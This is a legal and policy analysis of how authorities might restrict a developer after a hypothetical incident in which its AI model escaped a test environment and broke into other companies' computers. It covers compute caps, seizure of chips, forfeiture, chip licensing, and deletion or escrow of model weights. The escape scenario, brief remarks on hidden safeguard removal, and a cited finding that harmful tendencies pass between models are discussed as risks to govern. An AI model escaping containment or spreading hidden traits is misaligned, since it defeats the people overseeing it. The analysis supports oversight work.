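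Connecting that danger to the number of chips may be the hardest part for the authority. If one copy of a model runs on a few dozen chips, 5,000 chips can run more than a hundred copies, and halving the cluster would do little to stop one of them from escaping. The authority would do better to ban tests with any route to the internet until an outside reviewer had checked the test environment. A cap on chips makes more sense if the authority fears that the developer will train a more capable model before it can contain one. The cap should then cover training but exempt the computing used for monitoring and safety tests, or the developer would have a reason to cut both.

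After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The ruling would weaken the legal case for capping every AI developer's compute because of one company's breach. It would be less of an obstacle to capping only the company that had the breach, provided the authority examined that company's repair rather than assuming that the danger remained.

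According to Perez, after the drilling companies won their injunction, the department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that the injunction covered only the first one. Deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drillers later went bankrupt. A developer that defeats one cap in court could likewise face a second before it has recovered from the first.

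A cap on compute should also be worded precisely. A judge found Apple in contempt for undermining an order to allow links to outside payment options, partly by charging a commission on the resulting purchases. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't address what the company did. Until the Court rules, an authority should specify whether a cap covers rented chips and chips abroad, since a developer could otherwise move its work to them.

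If the European Commission capped a developer's compute under Article 93 of the AI Act, the cap would fit better as a measure against systemic risk than as a restriction on a model's availability. Such a measure requires an evaluation, which would need to cover the repaired model, because concern about the old version would not show that the new one needs restricting.

To show that the cap is proportionate, the Commission would then have to explain how fewer chips reduce the risk, why closer monitoring or a limit on one kind of training would not be enough, and why the cap should last six months instead of three. Six months would be reasonable if outside reviewers needed that long to test the repair, but the Commission should still be ready to lift the cap early if they finished in two months.

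The developer might offer the cap itself to avoid something worse, but this could make the cap harder to challenge later. In *Alrosa* (2010), the Court of Justice applied a lighter proportionality test to commitments that a company had volunteered in a competition case. The Commission had to check that the commitments addressed its concerns and that the company had not offered milder ones that were equally adequate. It did not have to search for the mildest solution itself. If EU courts treated commitments under the AI Act the same way, a developer that volunteered a six-month cap would find it hard to argue later that three months would have been enough.

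### Is a continuing restriction a disguised punishment?

The best argument against the cap is that it is a punishment if it no longer reduces any risk. The violation should then have to be proved, the penalty should be proportionate to it, and in serious American cases the developer should have the right to a jury. The miners' union won *Bagwell* with a similar argument.

The authority's best reply is that a developer that can end any case by stopping the violation can also resume it later. The risk is arguably greater with AI than it was with Hancock, whose name would have appeared on the list of directors if he had rejoined a board. A developer can turn off a safeguard or loosen a test environment without anyone outside the company noticing, and the first sign may be another attack.

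This is a good reason to keep the case open and make the developer report what it is doing. It is not enough to justify the cap, because it applies equally to a developer whose repair is excellent. Likewise, the government in *W. T. Grant* kept its right to sue but did not get its injunction.

The question is hardest when a repeat breach is unlikely but could cause very great harm, because the first evidence of recurrence may be the next disaster. The *W. T. Grant* test sets no fixed probability, and judges consider all the circumstances, so a court could reasonably accept a lower likelihood when many lives are at stake. But if an authority relies entirely on how dangerous advanced models are, its argument applies to every leading developer, including those that never had a breach. That argument calls for a general rule, which a legislature should make openly, rather than an order against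 one company that has repaired its fault.

Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a stopped AI system's return to service, or on what evidence. He proposes that emergency orders to companies such as compute providers state their reasons, the conditions for resuming and who can certify that those conditions are met. The orders would expire after a short period unless the authority justified renewing them, as would the emergency orders that the Atlantic Council proposed. If the compute cap expired in the same way, the authority would have to justify keeping it, which would reverse the burden of proof under Rule 60(b)(5).

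He also discusses proposals for chips that stop working unless a regulator or manufacturer periodically renews their authorisation. If officials do nothing, a developer using these chips loses its compute even after completely fixing the breach, whereas under an expiring order it would get its compute back.

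## Can a government keep seized computing hardware, and what would it cost?

An American authority can keep lawfully seized hardware while it needs the hardware as evidence or is asking a court to order its forfeiture, even if the developer has fixed the fault. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the constitutional ban on unreasonable seizures requires the government to return the hardware once neither reason applies. If the hypothetical developer's 10,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, holding them leaves $14.4 million worth of computing unused each month, and the government often wouldn't have to compensate the owner.

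The leading cases concern cars, phones and motorcycles, so their application to AI chips is an inference.

### When the reason for a seizure runs out

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Courts disagree about whether a seizure ends when the police take the property or continues for as long as they hold it. If the seizure continues, the government needs a good reason for as long as it keeps the property.

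Lamya Brewster lent her car to her brother-in-law, whose driving licence was suspended. Los Angeles police stopped him and impounded the car under a California law that generally required a 30-day hold. Three days later Brewster showed them proof of ownership and her own valid licence and offered to pay the fees, but they refused to release the car. In *Brewster v. Beck*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for her. Kozinski (2017), writing for the court, held that once the government's justification for a seizure lapses, it must end the seizure or find a new justification, which the police had not offered.

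A developer with a repaired model could argue that it is in Brewster's position. However, checking a repaired model is harder than checking her licence, which the police could do in a minute. An authority could reasonably say that its original justification lasts until someone has tested the repair. After that, it would need another reason to keep the hardware. The city argued that the 30-day hold was a penalty meant to deter unlicensed driving, and Kozinski did not decide whether it was lawful on that basis. An authority that kept chips to deter other developers would also have to defend the hold as a penalty.

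The federal appeals court in Washington also held, in *Asinor v. District of Columbia* (Katsas, 2024), that the government's continued possession of seized property must be reasonable. Police had arrested people at protests in 2020 and released them without charges, but kept their phones, in some cases for more than 14 months. The court relied partly on eighteenth-century English law, under which an owner could sue someone who lawfully borrowed a horse and then refused to return it. The government can still keep illegal goods and evidence for an ongoing case, and it may take some time to match property with its owner.

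In *Lee v. City of Chicago* (Kanne, 2003), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, took the opposite view. A stray bullet had hit Mark Lee's car, and the police impounded the car to look for evidence. They finished in ten days but wouldn't release it until he paid for towing and storage. Kanne held that the seizure was complete once the police had lawfully taken the car, so the Fourth Amendment did not govern its return. He worried that judges would have no workable standard for deciding when the government had kept something too long.

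Katsas has the better argument. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that a lawful seizure can become unreasonable because of its length, and *Lee* did not address that passage. But *Lee* is still the law in its circuit, and Pryor (2025), in *Carter v. Cook County Sheriff*, refused to overrule it. According to *Towing the Line* (Fuller-Wisner, 2026), the Third Circuit joined the Ninth and D.C. Circuits in 2025 in holding that keeping the property must also be reasonable, while five circuits still hold that only the initial taking must be. The Supreme Court declined to review *Brewster* in 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Los Angeles v. Brewster*) and had not resolved the split when Fuller-Wisner wrote in March 2026.

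So a developer's rights may depend on where its chips are. Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in California, where *Brewster* applies, but a developer with chips in Ohio or Tennessee would be subject to the Sixth Circuit's rule, which resembles *Lee*. That developer could still rely on due process and ordinary property law.

Even under *Brewster*, a legislature can supply the new justification for keeping seized property. The Ninth Circuit (2025) let a city keep guns that police had taken from a man because of someone else's threats. The city relied on a California statute that requires owners to apply for an eligibility check before recovering firearms. A similar statute for AI hardware could require a developer to pass an outside review before getting its chips back. That would give authorities a much firmer basis than they have now for holding chips after a safety breach is fixed.

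In the English Scopelight case, the Court of Appeal also held that the police could keep property for a new purpose, a possible private prosecution.

### Asking for the chips back

An owner can ask a federal court to return seized property by filing a motion under Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The judge must hear evidence on any disputed fact that matters, and can return the property on conditions that protect its later use as evidence. But in 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that a federal court had no jurisdiction to order the return of a Rolex to its owner, a man named Gasparyan, because state officials had seized it. If a state agency took a developer's chips, the developer might therefore have to go to a state court, even if federal officials were also investigating.

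An owner who wants seized hardware back also has to meet the deadlines for claiming it. *Carter* concerned a Chicago jail that destroyed prisoners' identity cards if nobody collected them within 45 days. Pryor held that the jail could treat the cards as abandoned because it had told the prisoners how to recover them and they had not tried. A company with lawyers is unlikely to miss the deadline for claiming 10,000 chips, but a small investor or supplier with a claim to some of them might miss a notice.

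The government's best reason for refusing to return seized property is that it needs the property as evidence. In *American Acceptance Corporation of SC v. Gietz*, Giles (2026) rejected a finance company's claim over two motorcycles that a sheriff was holding after a fatal shootout between gangs. The company had a lien on both, and a police captain had said it would have to wait several years to get them. Giles held that the company was due no further notice or hearing while the motorcycles were evidence in an active murder case.

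That reasoning works less well for AI chips. Most of the useful evidence about a model's behaviour is in logs, stored weights and network records, and a graphics chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Investigators could copy the storage drives, keep a few machines for examination, and return the rest. They might need more of the hardware if they suspected someone had tampered with its *firmware*, the low-level software that controls a chip, but they would rarely need all 10,000.

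If the government wants to forfeit the chips, the owner is entitled to a timely hearing. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), two women sued after Alabama police seized their cars because other people had been carrying drugs in them. Each waited more than a year to win her car back. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had a right to a timely forfeiture hearing, but not to a separate, earlier hearing on whether the police could keep the cars until then. To decide whether a hearing is timely, courts consider the length of the delay, the government's reason for it, whether the owner asked for a quicker decision, and how much the delay harmed the owner. In 1983 the Court accepted an 18-month delay in starting a case over seized cash. Chips lose value faster than cash, so a developer should have a better argument about harm, provided it asked for a prompt hearing.

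In most federal civil forfeiture cases, Congress lets owners ask for their property back while the case continues if losing it would cause substantial hardship, such as stopping a business from functioning. If the agency doesn't release it within 15 days, the owner can go to court, where the judge can require a bond, insurance or inspections. This could help a developer that needs its chips to serve customers, but the rule doesn't cover property held as evidence or property that the owner would probably use for further crimes. An authority that doubted the fix might invoke the second exclusion, although an unreliable model is not necessarily evidence that its developer will commit a crime.

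### Smuggled chips

The United States has seized AI chips, though from alleged smugglers rather than from a developer after a safety breach. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips without the required licences. Officials seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty.

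The law distinguishes between goods that are illegal to possess, such as heroin, and lawful goods used in a crime. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *One 1958 Plymouth Sedan v. Pennsylvania* (1965), about a car that had carried untaxed liquor. Returning heroin to its owner would frustrate the law, but owning a car is legal. An H100 in a Texas warehouse is also legal to own, although people often call smuggled chips contraband. The offence is exporting it without a licence, and the government still has to go through forfeiture to become its owner.

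The government has an easier case against a smuggler than against a developer because the chips are the goods that the smuggler was illegally exporting. US law expressly allows officials to seize and forfeit goods involved in an illegal export, and the hardship rule does not cover forfeitures under customs law or the main statute on illegal exports. A smuggler also has no equivalent to a developer's repair, because promising to stop does not change what it tried to do with those chips.

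The hypothetical developer bought or rented its chips lawfully and used them for lawful work. The fault was in the model and its test environment, and the same chips could run a repaired model or unrelated software. To keep the chips, the government would therefore need a statute that connects them to an offence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, allows the forfeiture of equipment that a convicted person used to commit the crime. It might cover the chips if staff had deliberately used the model to break into other companies' computers. If the model escaped by accident, prosecutors would struggle to prove the intent that the Act requires.

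### How far forfeiture can go

Forfeiture would end the argument about retention because the government would own the chips. Katsas noted that the Fourth Amendment no longer applies to the government's possession once title has passed, so the former owner has to challenge the forfeiture under other parts of the Constitution.

Those protections can be weak for an innocent owner. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), a man used a car he owned jointly with his wife to meet a prostitute. The state took the car, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that it owed his wife nothing for her share, although she hadn't known what he was doing. In 2000, Congress created a defence for innocent owners in most federal civil forfeitures. It protects owners who didn't know about the illegal use, or who did everything that could reasonably be expected to stop it once they found out. A cloud company that owned the chips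 the developer used could probably use this defence for the first breach, but less easily if it had seen warnings and kept supplying computing.

The main limit on the size of a forfeiture is the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. It rejected the government's attempt to take all of the $357,144 in cash that Hosep Bajakajian had tried to carry out of the United States without reporting it. The money was lawfully his, and he was taking it to pay a debt. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Court held that the ban also binds the states. Indiana had tried to take a man's $42,000 Land Rover for a drug offence with a maximum fine of $10,000, and its courts eventually ruled in his favour.

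Suppose the developer's chips cost $25,000 each, or $250 million in total. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If a court used that maximum to judge how serious a single violation was, forfeiting the whole cluster would look grossly disproportional. The comparison would help a developer less if its model had caused $300 million of damage, because judges also consider the harm. The government might also argue that the forfeiture was meant to prevent harm and so was not a fine, but that would be hard to defend once the breach had been fixed.

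Courts still allow some severe forfeitures. Bloomberg Law's *Chicago's Vehicle Forfeiture Scheme Upheld By Seventh Circuit* (2025) reports that the Seventh Circuit let Chicago take cars over unpaid tickets, rejecting the owners' argument that the city was really collecting debts. The Supreme Court's docket for *O'Donnell v. City of Chicago* (2026) shows that the owners petitioned for review in March 2026 and that the justices asked for a response in April.

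### Does the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A developer that got its chips back a year later, when they were worth much less, would want compensation for the lost value, but its claim would probably fail if the government had held the chips as evidence.

The most relevant decision is *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008). Federal investigators seized prescription drugs from a pharmacy they suspected of illegal sales. The drugs belonged to AmeriSource, an innocent wholesaler, and expired while the government held them. The federal appeals court that hears such claims held that the government owed AmeriSource nothing, because it had seized the drugs to enforce criminal law and not for a public use. The court wrote, as quoted by Giles, that the government has "wide latitude" to keep evidence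 during an investigation "regardless of the effect on that property". Although chips do not expire on a fixed date, a court that denied compensation for drugs that became worthless is unlikely to award it for chips that became outdated.

The developer's claim is stronger once the investigation is over. Giles also quotes a Third Circuit ruling that the government may not turn a seizure into a forfeiture in practice by keeping property indefinitely. Even then, the developer may not be awarded money. Katsas thought it unclear whether holding lawfully seized property for too long is a taking. Ambro (2025), in *Honda Lease Trust v. Malanga's Automotive*, rejected a takings claim by a company whose leased car had sat in a towing yard for nearly a year.

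The result could be different if the government used the chips. During the Second World War the US Army took over a laundry in Nebraska for more than three years, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the use of the business, including the value of its customer base. If an authority ran its own AI models on the developer's chips, it could hardly deny that it was putting private property to public use. The government might therefore have to pay only if it used the chips, which would give it an odd incentive to leave them idle when computing is scarce.

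The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the property of companies as well as individuals. The European Court of Human Rights usually treats a temporary seizure as a control on the use of property. Such a seizure must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights.

In *Smirnov v. Russia* (2007), police had seized a lawyer's computer as evidence and kept it for more than six years. The court found a violation of his property rights. The useful evidence was the information on the hard disk, which investigators had already examined, and the computer was not the product or instrument of a crime. A developer could make the same argument about its chips once the authority had copied the logs. But the court sometimes allows a government to put pressure on an innocent owner. In *Air Canada v.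 United Kingdom* (1995), customs officers found cannabis on an aircraft, seized the plane, and returned it the same day for £50,000. The court upheld the measure because it encouraged the airline to improve its security. An authority could defend a short hold on a cloud company's chips in the same way, though the comparison would be much weaker for a year-long hold.

### What 10,000 idle chips cost

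The simplest measure of the loss is what it would cost to rent the same computing:

10,000 chips × $2 per chip-hour × 720 hours = $14.4 million a month.

The $2 price is only illustrative. In January 2026 Amazon raised its price for reserving a machine with eight Nvidia H200s to $39.80 an hour in most regions, or just under $5 per chip. At that rate the monthly figure would be about $35.8 million. An H200 is more capable than an H100, and large customers negotiate discounts, so $5 is probably too high for a typical large cluster. Each $1 change in the hourly price per chip changes the monthly figure by $7.2 million.

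At $2 an hour per chip, a six-month hold would mean losing $86.4 million of computing. After about 17 months, the loss would equal the $250 million that the chips cost, so a long "temporary" hold can be about as expensive as forfeiture. Under the six-month cap at half capacity, the loss would be $43.2 million.

The chips also lose resale value. At the rate of improvement Sastry and colleagues estimate, the $250 million cluster would lose about $32 million to $40 million in six months and $60 million to $73 million in a year, unless a shortage kept prices high.

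Adding all of this depreciation to the $14.4 million a month would count much of the same loss twice, because the chips would have aged anyway and an owner who rents them out expects the rent to cover the fall in their value. Depreciation is more useful for estimating what the owner has left at the end. If a court ordered the government to return the chips after a year but awarded no money for lost use, the owner would get back hardware worth perhaps three-quarters of its original value.

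Leaving a cluster idle saves electricity. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s would draw about 12.5 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling, or 9,000 megawatt-hours a month. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, that is $720,000 a month, or 5% of the lost rental value. Including cooling would make the saving somewhat larger, but keeping such expensive machines idle would still be very wasteful.

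The developer's loss depends on whether it can find other chips. If it can, it pays roughly the market rent and keeps working. If chips are scarce, it may lose customers or fall behind competitors, which could cost it far more than $14.4 million a month. An authority that wants to keep pressuring the developer might welcome this loss, but one that only wants to check a repair would be punishing the developer unintentionally.

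An authority could avoid most of the depreciation by selling the chips and holding the money until the case ends. Federal forfeiture procedure allows such a sale when property is deteriorating or costs too much to keep, and the EU's 2024 directive on criminal assets has a similar rule for property that loses value quickly. But a sale works poorly if the developer is likely to win, because the developer would get cash when it needs computing power. Selling also makes no sense if the authority expects to return the chips as soon as an outside reviewer has approved the repair.

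### Chips that belong to someone else

Most developers rent their computing, so a seizure would often fall on a cloud company that committed no breach. *Honda Lease Trust* gives such an owner some procedural protection. Police in Butler, New Jersey, had a leased Honda towed because the driver's licence was suspended, and the towing company waited nearly a year to tell Honda Lease Trust, which owned the car. Judge Ambro held that the town's policy violated due process because it did not ensure prompt notice to the legal owner or give it a hearing to challenge the tow. He accepted that the car's falling value was part of the owner's loss. Honda had conceded that notice within a month would be soon enough, but a cloud company losing $14.4 million a month would have good reason to insist on hearing much sooner.

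Lenders also have claims on this hardware, because cloud companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed billions of dollars against their Nvidia chips. In *Gietz*, the police seizure put the motorcycle buyers in default on their loans, and the lender still could not get the motorcycles. If a chip loan also treated seizure as a default, lenders could demand repayment from a cloud company while the government held its main collateral. That might affect customers with no connection to the breach. An authority should therefore find out who owns the chips and who has lent against them before it acts, or at least soon afterwards.

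A cloud company's machines may also hold other customers' work. In 2011 the FBI removed racks of servers from a Virginia data centre while investigating one customer, and disrupted several unrelated services, including the bookmarking site Pinboard. Leading developers often rent whole clusters, so seizing the hardware used for their largest training runs would disrupt fewer other customers. The disruption would be greater for chips used to answer users' questions, if the cloud company shares those machines among customers.

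Somebody also has to look after the hardware. The 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each. Nvidia's own version of such a server weighs about 130 kilograms, so together they would weigh more than 160 tonnes, without cables, racks or cooling equipment. Moving them risks damage and would slow a restart of the cluster. Leaving them in place is more sensible, but the data-centre owner loses the space and may have to keep the machines secure at its own expense.

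After the US government shut down the file-sharing service Megaupload in 2012, Carpathia, which had leased Megaupload more than 1,100 servers, told the court it was spending $9,000 a day to preserve them. Prosecutors had copied what they wanted, but other parties objected to deleting the data, so Carpathia could not reuse the servers. It also could not get anyone to pay for them. An order that covers AI hardware should specify who pays for storage from the first day. Otherwise the bill may go to the owner, as Lee's did, or to a bystander such as Carpathia.

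### Limits without custody

An authority can often restrict a developer's computing without seizing any chips. The simplest way is to order the cloud company to supply the developer with fewer chips. Cloud companies already set quotas and suspend accounts, so they could do this today. Other customers could still use the chips, so the $14.4 million of computing a month need not go to waste. The developer could still lose a lot of money if its contract required it to pay for capacity it was no longer allowed to use.

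A quota works only if the authority knows about all the developer's suppliers. It also gives little independent control over a company like Google, which runs its models in its own data centres. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so it would have a financial interest in how long a quota on Anthropic lasted. The authority would need usage records and perhaps an outside auditor. The records could confirm how many chips the developer used, but not necessarily whether it was training a new model or testing the repair. A cloud company might infer this from patterns of activity, but customers' encryption and confidentiality terms limit what it can see.

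The other approach is to use chips that need periodic authorisation, as in the proposals that Perez discusses. One version, often called *offline licensing*, would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and installs firmware that the owner cannot alter without the manufacturer's signature.
2. The regulator issues a licence for that chip, with a limit on time or on the number of calculations, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
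3. The firmware checks the signature and counts down the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can deliver the licence as a file. To cap the developer at half its computing, a regulator could issue licences for 3.6 million chip-hours a month, half of what 10,000 chips can provide in 720 hours.

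Some of the parts needed for a licensing system already exist. When an H100 starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can prove to a remote computer which firmware it is running. Intel already sells some server processors with features that customers unlock through signed licences. But no regulator runs a licensing system for AI chips, and the H100s already in data centres were not sold with one. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie published a design that could add licensing through a firmware update. He estimated that existing chips with suitable security features could support it within a year, and thought the H100 probably had those features. He acknowledged that a physical attack could defeat the system, although it might be expensive to repeat on thousands of chips.

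A regulator could use quotas on the hypothetical developer now, but offline licensing is still only a design. Even a finished system would work only if the developer installed the update or had bought chips that came with it. Nvidia opposes remote shutdown mechanisms, arguing that hackers could exploit them. It has a commercial interest in opposing them, but the risk is real. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could authorise forbidden chips, and a licensing failure could stop thousands of chips belonging to companies that had no breach.

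The Fourth Amendment might also apply to these limits. The Supreme Court defines a seizure of property as a "meaningful interference" with someone's possessory interests. A developer whose chips stop working still has them in its building but can do very little with them, so a court might well treat a complete shutdown as a seizure. A partial quota on rented chips is harder to call a seizure, because the developer's right to them comes from a contract.

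Licensing would also let a regulator set the end date of a restriction in advance. If the chips had a trusted clock, the regulator could issue all the licences on the first day, allowing the developer half its usual computing for six months and full use afterwards. The developer would then regain full use even if the regulator did nothing more. But the regulator could not easily recall a licence it had already issued, so it would have to be confident that six months was long enough to check the repair.

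## What can be done with model weights after the fault is repaired?

An authority that holds a copy of a developer's model weights can return it, ban the developer from using the faulty version, place the weights in escrow, or order their destruction. Returning the copy matters little to a developer that has others. Orders about the developer's own copies matter much more, but they are hard to enforce because nobody can easily check that a model no longer exists.

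Since 2019, American regulators have ordered companies to delete models, sometimes years after the companies stopped the conduct the regulators objected to. Most of those companies had built their models from data they should not have had or kept. A repaired safety fault is a different kind of wrong, and the case for destroying the model is weaker.

### Four options

**Return** is the mildest option. The hypothetical developer is assumed from here on to have repaired its model by further training. It would benefit from getting the old version back mainly because the weights could then be stolen from one fewer place. The authority could achieve the same by erasing its copy and certifying the erasure, without the risk of another transfer.

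**A continuing ban on use** lets the developer keep the files but not run them. The authority can later lift the ban with the files intact, and it can allow exceptions, such as tests by safety researchers. Outsiders might notice if the developer offered the old version to the public again, but they would be unlikely to notice staff using it inside the company. The ban should also cover lightly altered copies, or the developer could change a few weights and claim to have a different model.

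**Weight escrow** borrows from the software industry, where companies have long left source code with a third party so that customers can get it if the supplier goes bankrupt. An authority could adapt the practice to a faulty model:

1. The developer encrypts the faulty version, gives the encrypted file to the escrow holder, and deletes its other copies.
2. The developer, the authority and the holder each receive one share of the key, and any two shares unlock the file.
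3. A written agreement states who may unlock it and when, for example for a court case or a test of the repair.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key this way in 1979. In simplified form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party gets one other point on the line. Two parties together can draw the line and read off the key. One party alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A thief who stole the file and one share could not decrypt it. The weak step is the first, deleting the developer's other copies, because escrow doesn't control the model if any of them remain.

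**Destruction**, if complete, removes the risks of theft and reuse. It also destroys evidence, and a court that later found the order unjustified could not undo the destruction.

### Can anyone prove that a model is gone?

A developer has many copies of a model. It saves snapshots during training, makes backups, and loads the weights onto servers in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. It may also have compressed versions that cost less to run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

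Inspectors can search for a file by its *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. But changing one weight produces a completely different hash, so the search finds only exact copies, and only on drives the inspectors can access. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied partly on sworn statements. For example, it required the photo-app company Everalbum to confirm its deletions in writing under penalty of perjury. Such a statement is more credible from a large company, where several employees would need to stay quiet about a hidden copy, but regulators still have to trust the developer.

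A deleted model's abilities can also remain in other models. In *distillation*, a developer gives one model a large number of prompts, records the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model may have much of the first's ability, but it has its own weights, so a search for the first would miss it. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model.

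A fault may also survive the deletion of the model that had it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model could pick up another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the other had written, which never mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect appeared when both models started from the same or closely matched weights, as successive versions from one developer might. An authority that ordered the deletion of a faulty model would therefore need to find out which newer models had learned from its answers. Deleting all of those too might destroy most of the developer's products.

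None of the four options does much about a model whose weights are already public, because the developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA. A court could order Meta to delete the model, but the order would not bind the people who hold millions of other copies.

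### What the FTC has ordered companies to delete

The FTC first ordered model deletion in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to target advertisements. Wilf-Townsend describes that order and the later ones in detail. The four best-known orders are below.

| Company and year | Alleged wrong | What the company had to destroy | Had the conduct stopped? |
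|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Harvesting Facebook users' personal data while claiming to collect nothing that identified them | The data, and any algorithm that came even partly from it | Yes; the company had shut down in 2018 |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition, and keeping photos after they deactivated their accounts | The photos, and models developed with them | Apparently; the allegations run to 2019, and the app closed in 2020 |
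| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its app Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data, and models developed with it | Partly; WW had changed its sign-up process, but the FTC alleged that the new one was also inadequate |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Using a biased face-recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals | Customers' photos and videos, and models derived from them | Yes; Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020 |

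The companies had to delete their models even though they had stopped the conduct. The FTC's reasoning, as Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter put it, was that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they develop with it (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). A company that stops collecting data continues to benefit from the model it built until that model is deleted.

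The FTC has not always insisted on deletion. When it fined Google over children's data on YouTube in 2019, it let the company keep its algorithms, which Commissioner Rohit Chopra criticized in his dissent. In 2023 it barred Amazon from using certain Alexa voice recordings to build or improve models, but let the company keep its existing models. The camera maker Ring had to delete its models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible".

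The Rite Aid settlement went further by extending model deletion to third parties, according to *FTC's Rite Aid Order*, a trade-press analysis. This makes sense because models are easy to copy. In January 2025 the FTC used similar deletion language in orders against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, two companies that trade in location data, so its recent orders still cover models as well as the data behind them.

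These orders are weak legal precedents. The FTC resolves most privacy cases by settlement. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion and no company had challenged the FTC's authority to order it. The terms companies have accepted may be harsher than those a court would impose on a developer that contested the order.

### Impounding a model under copyright law

Copyright law gives courts a clearer statutory basis for both holding and destroying property. Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court can impound (take into custody) allegedly infringing copies while a case is pending, on terms it considers reasonable. At the end of the case, it can order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition". Both powers also cover articles that can be used to make infringing copies, traditionally including printing plates and moulds.

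A model might be such an article if it can reproduce the text it learned from. Wilf-Townsend notes that Google researchers got more than 10,000 memorised passages out of ChatGPT. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models and any others that incorporate its articles. The court doesn't have to grant the request, even if the newspaper wins. Before ordering destruction, it would consider whether the harm is irreparable, whether money would be enough, how an order would affect each side, and what the public interest requires.

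European courts have disagreed about whether weights contain copies, though under different national laws. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the pictures used to train it.

In the largest American settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files but not its models. A judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026, covering about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each before fees, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The terms fit a different judge's 2025 ruling that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had acquired lawfully but had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion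 Warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic had kept pirated copies even after deciding not to use them for future training.

Impoundment is the closest current law comes to a temporary hold on weights, and a judge could probably include escrow in its terms. Because impoundment is a remedy for copyright infringement, a safety authority can't use it against a model that broke into other companies' computers. But a legislature could copy its structure, in which the court orders temporary custody first and decides on destruction only at the end of the case.

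### When is deletion justified?

Wilf-Townsend supports model deletion in some cases but criticises the FTC's version as a "no bad bytes" rule, which requires a company to delete a model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed.

He illustrates the problem with Shakespeare, whose complete works have 884,647 words. Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At about 75 words per 100 tokens, the complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, so Shakespeare would be about 0.000009% of the training data. If using his works had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would still require OpenAI to delete all of GPT-4.

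Wilf-Townsend argues that the label "algorithmic disgorgement" is often misleading, because ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit that a wrong produced. He proposes that a court first estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. Otherwise, the court should consider how culpable the company was, whether a milder order would work, and whether deletion would hurt some people more than refusing it would hurt others.

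The hypothetical developer has a strong argument that destroying its model would be disproportionate. The model is valuable because it can write programs and answer questions, and very little of that value came from the fault that let it escape. If the developer saved time and money by testing carelessly, as an authority might argue, a court could take those savings without destroying the model.

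The developer's culpability depends on facts that the hypothetical case leaves open. Wilf-Townsend's example of knowing misconduct is Amazon, which found several times over several years that it had failed to delete location data, and each time failed to correct the problem. If the developer's staff had seen the model try to escape before and kept testing it in the same way, deleting the model weights would be easier to defend.

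*Hardship.* Wilf-Townsend compares a developer to a landowner who builds partly on a neighbour's land by mistake. Courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay if the intrusion is small and removing it would be very expensive. They still somewhat favour the neighbour, because the builder broke the law. Deleting every version of the hypothetical model would resemble demolishing the building, and would also hurt customers who had built products on the model. Deleting only the faulty version would do the developer little harm, since it already has a better one.

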